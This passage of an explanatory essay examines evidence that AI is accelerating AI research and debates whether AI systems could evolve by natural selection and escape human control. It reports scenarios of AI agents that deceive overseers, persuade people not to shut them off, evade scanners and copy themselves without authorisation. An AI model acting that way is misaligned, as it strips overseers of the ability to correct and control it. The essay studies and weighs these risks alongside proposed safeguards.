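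Much of this dispute is about what kind of AI to imagine. Computers could not choose which matrix to invert, so people remained the bottleneck, but that choice is cognitive work, which an AGI could do by definition. The history of computing is therefore a good guide to the effects of AI that does some cognitive tasks, but not to those of AGI. An AGI would still face delays that don't come from thinking, such as the time drug trials take. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives another example from an Anthropic paper on self-improvement, which is that an election can't be held before the constitution allows it, however intelligent the AI is.

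Weak links can also leave room for a large speed-up. If a tenth of the work stayed at its old pace, research could become at most ten times faster, which would fit a century of progress into ten years.

### Thorstad's case against the explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad goes further than the economists in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing against the claim that self-improving machines would get better at an accelerating rate until they were far more intelligent than people. He writes that such a strong claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it. He expects improvement to slow because good ideas become harder to find, research has bottlenecks, and chips and energy supplies have physical limits.

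He adds that performance often improves slowly even when resources grow exponentially. Chess programs, for example, gain roughly the same number of rating points each time their computing power doubles. If machine intelligence behaves like this, exponential growth in computing power would make machines smarter only at a steady pace.

Defenders of the explosion can answer several of these points. Ideas about chips became harder to find for forty years while chips kept doubling in density, because the industry added researchers faster than the problems got harder. Thorstad's argument therefore works only if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI adds research effort. The estimate for the whole economy would imply that it does, but the estimate for chips would not.

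The chess example depends on the choice of scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above can expect about a hundred times as much. When the rating lead grows steadily, that ratio grows exponentially. Intelligence has no natural unit that would settle which description is correct, so it is more useful to ask what a machine can do in competition with people.

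Physical limits would certainly end an intelligence explosion eventually. But brains need far less power than AI chips, which suggests that today's chips are far from the limit. An explosion that stopped after making AI research a thousand times as productive would not be a mathematical singularity, but it might matter just as much to the people living through it.

Thorstad's complaint about evidence was fair when he made it. Good and his successors had argued from what machines might do, and almost nobody had measured whether AI was speeding up AI research. Researchers have since begun to measure it.

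### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff who worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models.

The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That may mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors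 do.

A faster pace does not by itself show that AI is the cause. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index had already begun rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers started building "thinking" models. A new method like this can speed up progress once without starting a loop. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the latest acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025.

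Outsiders can't check that guess. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations.

Two other limits matter for the intelligence explosion. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not carry over to messier work. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers reported "signs of life". METR therefore found people designing AI's successor with a great deal of help from AI, rather than a machine designing its successor alone, as Good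 described.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. The result surprised some experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

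Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better ways to use it. If the growth in computing power has not changed, the researchers' contribution must have sped up by more than overall progress has, perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour speeds up, the researchers' progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace of their contribution then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve.

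Other estimates differ widely. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that speeding up research labour about five times would double overall progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the improvement it was then seeing, which Redwood interprets as a labour speedup of about forty times. The labour speedup needed to double progress is therefore uncertain by a factor of about eight, which makes Cotra's figure of ten uncertain too.

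Cotra's estimate gives some support to both sides. Getting only twice the progress from ten times the labour is what we would expect if experiments were a weak link that slowed research. Yet progress still doubled, and Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if AI keeps adding research labour faster than ideas get harder to find and experiments get scarcer, and one year of data from one company cannot show that it will.

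### A quarter of the research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, adds that the share had been about 1% in March and that Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of the work measured fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

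This figure measures who directs the work, not its speed. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of research, and that part no longer took people any time, the rest would take 74% of the original time, so research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if many of the agents do work that nobody would have bothered with before.

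The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate Claude. Such a bias could explain the level of the estimate more easily than its rise since March, because a constant bias would have inflated the earlier figure too. But people still have to check the work, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

### Choosing the next experiment

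Experiments need expensive computing power, so a researcher who learns more from each one makes more progress with the same chips. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. In each run, a model or a human expert decided which experiments to do and what to conclude, while the same AI coding agent carried them out. Each had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. They recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

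The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. If an expert needed the full 40 hours to reach a certain score, the model would need about 17. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was fairly clearly more efficient, but it is uncertain by how much. A run also cost about $280 for the model, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

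The models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good result, but the quality of their results has not risen as sharply.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas, using a model to classify 540 final submissions by how far each departed from published work. They found none with a newly invented component. They classified the experts' submissions in the same way and found none there either, so the result doesn't show that AI can't invent. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something new.

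TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, and its problems come with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Real AI research also uses far more than one chip and often has no reliable score at all.

These gaps matter because forecasts depend heavily on the result. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into a model from the AI Futures Project, the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes judgement improves as quickly in real laboratories as on eight small problems.

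### Fast research in a slow economy

The evidence for a feedback loop comes from AI research, where experiments run on computers and results arrive in hours or days. Most of the economy doesn't work like that. AI could improve as chips did while technology in general improves slowly, in which case both of Bloom and colleagues' estimates would describe the coming years. A company could have systems far more capable than any human researcher before economists saw anything unusual in national output.

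That combination would not fully support either side. It would fit the slow changes that Narayanan and Kapoor expect in hospitals and factories, but Jones thinks weak links may bring the risks sooner even as they delay the benefits. A firm has to get every link in the chain right to produce something, whereas an attacker has to break only one. An AI with superhuman skill at software could help someone bring down the financial system even if it had little effect on output.

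## Can AI systems evolve by natural selection?

Ngo doubted that machines would have the drive to survive that natural selection gave humans and chimpanzees. If AI systems evolved by natural selection, they could acquire such a drive without anyone intending it, which would close a gap in the second species argument.

### Lewontin's conditions

Natural selection doesn't require genes or cells. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

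- *Variation*: members of a population differ from one another.
- *Heredity*: offspring tend to resemble their parents in those differences.
- *Differential reproduction*: some variants survive and reproduce more than others because of those differences.

The blogger bturtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, finds that language models meet all three conditions for natural selection. Models vary because developers copy a base model and modify it in many ways. They inherit traits, since an exact copy is identical to its parent and a modified one usually keeps most of its parent's traits. They are also copied at different rates. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the most popular have millions of downloads and the least popular have none.

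Downloads are a rough measure of reproduction. A model may be popular because its maker is famous, and a million people can download it without anyone making a new variant. But developers also choose models for their speed, size and performance, and modified versions inherit these traits. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) also concludes that modern AI meets the conditions for evolution.

Dogs, wheat and many products in a competitive market also meet the conditions for natural selection, so meeting them is little evidence of danger. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) argues that computers can't evolve to succeed humans until they can copy themselves without human help and keep getting better at it. This is too strict as a test of evolution, since wheat evolves even though farmers have to sow it, but it is a better test of whether something could spread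 against people's wishes.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich treat natural selection as a matter of degree, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The table applies some of their criteria to AI.

| | Typical natural selection | AI models today |
|---|---|---|
| Source of differences | Small random mutations and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers, some of them large |
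| Source of inherited traits | One or two parents | Any model or published idea that developers borrow from |
| What decides which variants multiply | Success at surviving and reproducing | Choices by developers, companies and users |

Boudry and Friederich think that borrowing between family lines weakens natural selection. But bacteria often pick up genes from unrelated bacteria and still evolve antibiotic resistance very quickly. The last row matters more for predicting what AI will be like, and most of the dispute is about whether it will stay true.

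### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition could produce selfish AI even if nobody sets out to build it. By "selfish" AI he means a system that pursues its own interests with little regard for people. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

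He illustrates this with companies that give AI agents goals and limits. A careful firm tells its agent not to break the law, while a careless firm tells its agent not to get caught. The careless firm's agent has all the options the other agent has and more, so it tends to earn more. Competitors then copy the careless firm or lose business. As the agents build up good records, firms stop checking their work. Agents that persuade people not to switch them off also last longer. After many rounds, the most common agents are deceptive and hard to remove.

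Some animals evolve to help others, mainly relatives or those likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would protect people from AI systems that had surpassed them. He also thinks a few careful developers couldn't solve the problem, because less careful ones would outcompete them.

Hendrycks's argument works only if cheating is profitable. Suppose an agent earns its firm an extra $1 million each time it breaks a rule, and the firm pays $20 million each time regulators find out. Breaking rules is then profitable only if regulators catch fewer than one case in twenty. If they catch more than that, the same competition favours honest agents. His conclusion therefore depends on how well people can monitor what their agents do, and monitoring gets harder as the agents become more capable.

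### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), that current trends may soon produce AI systems that copy themselves with heritable differences and so can undergo natural selection. They distinguish two ways in which AI could evolve. In the *breeder scenario*, people decide which variants to copy. In the *ecosystem scenario*, nobody decides, and the variants that spread best become common.

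Programmers have been breeding software since the 1960s. They generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best, vary those and repeat. A recent example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It uses a language model to rewrite one of them, tests the new version and saves it if it does well.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think techniques like this are "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still choose the tests, so an agent produces offspring only if it does well on the programming tasks its designers picked. He is right that people control the selection, but the system shows that a person no longer has to think of each useful, heritable change.

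More than 30 years ago the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a small virtual ecosystem in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray set no goal for them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes what followed. Some programs became parasites, dropping their own copying instructions and using their neighbours'. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperating programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

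Ray gave his first program the ability to copy itself, but even that ability can arise by chance. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Richards (2026) started with random 32-byte programs and let them interact in pairs and mutate. Some began to copy themselves. Richards also let programs interact more often if they solved an algebra problem, and the population evolved both to copy itself and to solve the problems. Favoring programs that solved problems made compact, robust ways of copying appear sooner, because these left more memory for the task.

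A language model could not arise this way, because a large model's weights take up trillions of bits, while a 32-byte program is only 256 bits long. The experiments are better evidence about what happens once copying starts. In Tierra, parasites and cheats appeared among programs far too simple to plan anything.

### How imperfect control selects for escape

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect that imperfect control of evolving AI will give an advantage to variants that can get around it. Similarly, an antibiotic that kills most of the bacteria in an infection tends to leave the resistant ones alive.

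Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading, and one in 10,000 has an inherited quirk that hides it from a scanner. Each scan deletes 99% of the visible copies and none of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply back to a million.

| | Share of copies that are hidden |
|---|---|
| At the start | 0.01% |
| After one scan | 1% |
| After two scans | 50% |
| After three scans | 99% |

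The first scan would look like a great success because it would remove almost 99% of the copies, but the third would remove only about half.

AI systems can evolve by natural selection only if their copies differ in ways that descendants inherit. Most computer viruses have no source of variation, according to Boudry and Friederich, so a person usually has to write the next version. A language model that could rewrite its own code would have a source of variation.

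The PNAS paper adds that, in the breeder scenario, developers' own selection could weaken their control over AI. For thousands of years people have bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't help the animals escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it deceive or evade them. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this makes an escape both easier and more likely.

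Boudry disagrees. He points out that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that these programs are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. However, chess programs, like AlphaGo, model nothing beyond the board. AI agents are a better test, and developers have been selecting them for only a few years.

### Seven thousand years or nine months

Hendrycks notes that evolution depends on the number of generations that pass, not the number of years. Suppose a variant makes up one in a million of a population and leaves 5% more offspring than the others. Its numbers relative to the rest grow by a factor of 1.05 each generation. It reaches half the population after n generations, where:

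1.05ⁿ = 1,000,000

n = ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.05) ≈ 283

| Length of a generation | Time for 283 generations |
|---|---|
| 25 years, as in humans | About 7,000 years |
| Six months, if a developer replaced its main model twice a year | About 140 years |
| One day | About nine months |
| One hour | About 12 days |

With daily generations, the variant would make up less than 1% of the population for the first six months, then grow to half of it over the next three. Anyone who waited for it to become common before acting would lose two-thirds of the available time.

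The second row shows why the number of generations is a weak argument about today's flagship models, since there are few of them and each takes months to build. Prompts, memory files and small add-ons to a model can change many times a day, so they could evolve much faster than the models.

The calculation also leaves out luck. A variant that begins as a single copy usually dies out before its advantage has much effect. With a 5% advantage, only about one in ten such variants would survive.

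Selection can spread only variants that already exist, so the pace of evolution also depends on how quickly useful new ones appear. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give several reasons to expect them to appear faster in software than in biology. Copies of a model inherit what it learned in training, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built up at work. Developers can also merge two models, or move an add-on from one to another. And a language model could work out what ability it lacks and look for code that provides it, instead of depending on a lucky mutation.

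Some evidence counts against very fast evolution. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports that when systems try to improve themselves without help, most level off quickly. Short generations make little difference if useful variants run out after a few rounds.

### What rabies can do without a brain

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that evolving AI could do harm long before AGI. Their example is the rabies virus, which has five genes and no nervous system but can make a dog aggressive enough to bite, spreading the virus through the dog's saliva. They call AGI an arbitrary threshold, and think a more critical one may be the point at which AI can evolve towards ever greater complexity. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper, similarly argues that physical robots with only an animal's intelligence could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated as ants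 do.

An evolving AI system could harm people without being hostile. It would use computing power and electricity that people also need, and the more efficiently it copied itself, the more it would take. Cyanobacteria, for example, made much of the planet unliveable for earlier microbes by releasing oxygen.

If this is right, a danger could arise even if machines never became more intelligent than people, as the second species argument requires. But the rabies example supports a weaker conclusion than loss of control. Rabies kills tens of thousands of people a year, but it has never determined how people use land or which species survive. People also have a vaccine, because they can study the virus, which can't study them. The virus also evolved over a very long history of infecting mammals. A newly evolving AI would have no such history with people, although it might have learned a good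 deal about them from their writing.

### Dogs, cats and docile machines

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in both a broad and a narrow sense. The broad sense, set by Lewontin's conditions, covers any selection, including a breeder's choice of puppies. The narrow sense covers only *blind* selection, in which no intelligent being chooses, and the tendency towards selfishness comes from this kind. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI meets the broad definition but then concludes that it will tend towards selfishness, which follows only from the narrow one.

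Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, but many breeds are gentle and obedient because owners killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich say AI is domesticated in the same sense, meaning that people control its reproduction. Companies decide which systems to build and release, so GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Customers mostly want helpful systems that do as they are told.

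A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous because of what its breeder wants. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Breeders also get traits they didn't foresee or want. People who liked flat-faced dogs produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, if users keep returning to whichever chatbot they enjoy most, and developers train the next version to please them, both may end up selecting for flattery without intending to.

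The PNAS paper objects that no single breeder is in charge, so AI development looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and online platforms, criminals and hobbyists all want different things from one. Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without any central plan, and different owners' tastes pulled dogs in many directions. He argues that such differing demands make it less likely that all AI systems will end up with the same dangerous traits.

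That answer makes a universal drift towards selfishness less likely. It is less reassuring about the worst case, because one owner with bad intentions or poor security could be enough to release a system that copies itself.

### When domesticated things escape

Domestication can be reversed. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, notes that domestic species have often re-established themselves in the wild, despite traits that make life there harder. Boudry thinks something similar will plausibly happen to AI at some point, by accident or on purpose. He and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies.

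Boudry and Friederich point out that an escaped AI, if sufficiently intelligent, could plan its own changes as a breeder does, rather than evolve blindly. It might then avoid becoming more selfish over time, but people would no longer decide how it changed.

Boudry doesn't think feral AI would be catastrophic. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe, and he thinks obedient AI systems would help hunt down feral ones. One reader of his essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, so escaped AI might also keep some of the docility bred into it. How long that docility lasted would depend on whether it made the AI easier to catch.

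Boudry also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That is usually true, partly because a parasite that kills every host has nowhere left to live. A feral AI would be in a similar position if it needed people to run power stations, but not if it had its own robots to do the work. New diseases can also be much worse than old ones. The amphibian trade spread a fungus around the world that has apparently wiped out dozens of amphibian species, many of which had no previous exposure to it.

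Boudry acknowledges one major exception, the many large animals that humans drove to extinction. He thinks the case of AI is different because those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI on their side. His optimism therefore depends on people having AI systems that are as capable as the feral ones and reliably loyal.

### The July exchange

In a letter to PNAS, Boudry argued that the paper overstated how close AI was to dangerous evolution. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2 July 2026) defended both the warning and its urgency, partly by appeal to the precautionary principle. Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* on his blog.

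Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeding can fail, because developers can test only what a complex system does and can't fully see why it does it. A system that fails catastrophically once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests, but at a billion uses a day it would fail about a thousand times a day.

Boudry grants that this is a risk but points out that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics. Unlike a single dangerous dog, however, a model that a developer has misjudged may exist in millions of copies with the same flaw.

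The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deception gives AI leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and that AI could use this leverage to gain the ability to copy itself. Boudry answers that language models only appear to deceive. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't understand the trick either, but the genes for the pattern spread because the trick works. He argues that language models in use are different because their future copies don't depend on whether they fool anyone.

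Developers use people's ratings to train later models, so a model that misleads users into rating it highly can affect its successors. Boudry notes that developers retrain models when they find deception, which he sees as domestication working properly. But retraining removes only the deception that developers notice, and what remains may be harder to detect.

Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. They accept that this ability didn't come from evolution, but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. To evolve, the copies would also need inherited differences, as well as chips and electricity that nobody cut off during the process.

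In April the authors had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that wild animals had carried the virus's ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. The authors replied that they meant people had known the possible routes to a new pandemic in advance and could have regulated them, though Boudry doubts that anyone knew them all.

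Boudry supports the authors' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon such a ban might be needed.

### When could a system become a lineage?

A ban requires some way to tell which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, published in PNAS on 10 July, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to enforce until regulators can measure it. They would have regulators ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their assessment covers five properties:

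1. The system can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
2. Changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
3. It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting or retraining itself.
4. Something favours some versions over others, such as test scores, profits or success at avoiding detection.
5. It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser, cloud computers or robots.

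Many current agents have several of these properties to some degree. An agent that keeps notes, rewrites its own instructions and uses a browser arguably has the second, third and fifth, and its developer's tests supply the fourth. The most important remaining barrier is therefore the lack of unsupervised copying. Rana and Singh would keep this barrier in place by forbidding systems to deploy themselves or obtain cloud computing on their own. They would also require developers to record each system's ancestry and test in advance that it can be shut down.

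Despite the paper's title, most of these are rules, not measured thresholds. A measure from epidemiology might help, the average number of people each infected person infects. The equivalent for AI would be the average number of copies each unauthorised copy makes before someone deletes it. If 1,000 copies each make 0.8 more on average, the tenth generation has about 107 copies, and the line eventually dies out. If each makes 1.2, the tenth generation has about 6,200.

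On this measure, control doesn't have to be perfect to work, although the PNAS paper says that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". Control has to keep the average below one and eliminate the copies quickly, because the longer they survive, the more chances they have to produce a variant whose average the same controls can't keep below one.

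## Would AI be a major evolutionary transition?

Eörs Szathmáry, one of the biologists who warned about evolvable AI, also helped create the standard way of ranking evolutionary change. His 1995 book with John Maynard Smith, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, describes a handful of events that changed how evolution itself works. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he warned that AI could bring about another transition, in which it "will replace or at least dominate humans". Whether that transition would count as major depends on the definition, and biologists no longer agree on one.

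### The list of 1995

One of the two marks of a major transition that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry looked for is a new way of storing and passing on information. In early life, RNA both carried genetic information and catalyzed many chemical reactions. DNA later took over storage. Because DNA is more stable, living things could become far more complex, as Open Forum explains.

The other mark of a major transition is that units that once reproduced independently can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The distant ancestors of a human skin cell lived alone and divided whenever they had enough food. A skin cell can still divide, but its descendants die with the body, and only eggs and sperm can start a new one.

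The list has eight entries, which *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* and *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* summarise between them.

| Before | After | Do formerly independent units now reproduce as one? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Groups of molecules inside simple cells | Yes |
| Separate genes | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA | DNA | No |
| Simple cells, such as bacteria | Complex cells with a nucleus | Yes |
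| Asexual reproduction | Sexual reproduction | Doubtful: neither parent can reproduce alone, but they remain separate |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | Yes |
| Solitary animals | Colonies, such as beehives | Yes |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

DNA and language are on the list only because they changed how information is passed on. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* explains that changes in inheritance mattered so much to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry because such changes alter what can evolve afterwards. For example, genes on the same chromosome replicate at the same time, so they compete less with one another and can form networks that separate genes could not.

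### How language lost its place

Many biologists now reserve the term "major transition" for changes in individuality. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, a 2023 review, defines one as an event in which individuals that once lived independently form a new, higher-level individual. The parts of that individual depend on one another, work towards shared reproduction and have little conflict. The review's standard examples are the complex cell, the multicellular body and the insect colony.

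Human language fails this test. People who talk to one another still have their own children, and no society produces daughter societies as a beehive does. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) lists events that other scientists have proposed as very unlikely steps on the way to humanity. It marks the origin of life, the complex cell and complex multicellular life as major transitions, but not the origin of *Homo sapiens*.

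Not all researchers accept this narrowing. Szathmáry's 2015 revision of the list has seven transitions and still ends with human societies and language, according to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*. Other researchers think humans did become parts of a larger individual. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that a closed band of people and its culture formed such an individual more than half a million years ago.

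*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* explains that most claims of a major transition leave out reproduction. People have become so specialised that no small group could produce everything it uses, but this dependence does not give a society the ability to reproduce. Humans also have not evolved anything like the division between breeders and sterile workers found in honeybees.

Something can fail the narrower test and still rank among the largest changes in history, as language does.

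### AI against both versions

The table applies both versions to AI in late 2026, first by itself and then in combination with people.

| Test | AI by itself | People together with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A new way of storing and passing on information (1995) | Largely yes: files of weights hold skills, and computers can copy them exactly | Partly: AI carries knowledge between generations, but so do books and schools |
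| Formerly independent units reproduce only as parts of a whole (both versions) | No: a developer can copy one agent from a team and run it alone | No: people have children without AI |
| Parts that depend on one another (narrow version) | Seldom | One-sided: AI needs people, who can live without it |
| A whole whose offspring resemble it (narrow version) | Only when people do the copying | No |

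The paper on evolvable AI points to trends that resemble earlier transitions, such as growing complexity and teams of agents that make it unclear what counts as a single AI. Open Forum replies that these trends also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. It names two developments that would qualify, with very different consequences for people. AI could become a new realm of intelligent life, or people and machines could evolve into a new kind of individual.

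### Replacement

AI would become a separate lineage if AI systems inherited their weights, code and instructions from other AI systems without human help. Researchers could recognise such a lineage by finding unauthorised copies still spreading after many generations, with differences traceable from parent to offspring.

This would have a good claim to be a major transition under the 1995 definition, because inheritance would no longer depend on genes or human learning. It would not be one under the narrow definition, which requires a new kind of individual. Grey squirrels, for example, have replaced red squirrels across most of England without one appearing. If AI replaced people in the same way, it would be a catastrophe for people, but biologists who use the narrow definition would class it as an extinction.

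The canine transmissible venereal tumour is a cancer that began as the cells of one dog and now spreads between dogs during mating. It has evolved as a separate lineage for a very long time. Evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey uses such cancers as a precedent in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). They are new populations subject to natural selection, but a tumour and its host don't form a new individual, because each reproduces at the other's expense or without the other. An AI that escaped and spread by itself would be in much the same position, as a new evolving population that doesn't form a new individual with humans.

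A completely new realm of life might be closer to the origin of life than to any later major transition. *The first major transition* (2026) argues that the origin of life differs from all the others because selection was not yet acting on established living things. But self-copying AI would not arise unaided as life did, because people would have built both the copying machinery and the thing it copied.

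### Devices passed from parent to child

A merger would require people and AI to become one *unit of selection*, meaning something that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences as a whole. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that this could happen surprisingly easily. He distinguishes *fraternal* transitions, which join relatives, such as the cells of a body, from *egalitarian* ones, which join unlike partners. The complex cell is an egalitarian case, because it began when two different microbes combined. He thinks a human beehive, with one breeding line and a caste of sterile workers, is extremely unlikely. A partnership between people and AI seems to him much more achievable, under three conditions:

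1. Each person has an AI device whose contents change in response to how that person uses it.
2. Those contents affect how many children the person has.
3. When the person has a child, somebody copies the contents to the child's device.

A law or custom that made parents pass on their AI to their children would be enough, even if the AI never entered human DNA and couldn't copy itself. Rainey calls this kind of outside help *scaffolding* because it gives a partnership the reproduction and heredity it lacks.

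He illustrates the idea with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Experimenters put mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the mixtures and used each to start two new wells with about 100 cells apiece. When they chose at random, the green strain grew faster and had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they chose the mixtures closest to yellow, the color of an equal mix of red and green cells, both strains survived. The experimenters' rule made selection act on the pair, even though the bacteria had no tendency to form a partnership.

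Rainey expects partners under such a rule to evolve ways of staying together. In one example, only one in ten daughter mixtures resembles its parent. If a red cell mutates to interact more with green cells, and half of its mixture's daughters then resemble their parent, that line produces five times as many successful daughters per round. Other things being equal, it gains 125-fold on the rest in three rounds. Eventually the partners might not need the rule. In the human case, people would come to depend on the AI they had inherited.

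Researchers could test this by checking whether children's AI systems resemble their parents' more than strangers' do. They would also have to show that some combinations of person and AI lead to more surviving children, after allowing for wealth and education. Some inheritance already occurs, since parents hand down phones, apps and subscriptions.

Today's AI meets the third condition poorly. Most people use models from a few companies, and an update reaches parents, children and strangers alike. This is more like catching a cold from a neighbour than inheriting a trait from a parent. Rainey thinks inheritance from only one parent would work best, as with mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. He also worries that a government or religious group could tamper with what parents pass on, so that the copies carry that group's aims into the next generation.

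Time is a greater obstacle, because the bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations take about 875 years. A child would inherit the contents of an AI system decades out of date, unless somebody kept transferring them to newer models. Selection on families would hardly have started before the technology had changed beyond recognition.

### Hammers and herds

Rainey considers the objection that hammers also affect people's lives and pass between generations. He answers that AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so each can adapt to the other much faster.

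Livestock are a harder case than hammers. A herding family passes its cattle to its children, and the new herd descends from the old one. Good herds helped children survive, and the ability to digest milk as an adult spread among peoples who kept dairy animals. Herds were therefore inherited and affected their owners' reproduction, and people and cattle evolved in response to each other for thousands of years. Yet people and cattle can still breed without one another, and biologists don't usually call a family and its herd an individual. A partnership may therefore meet Rainey's conditions and come under selection without the partners ever becoming one individual.

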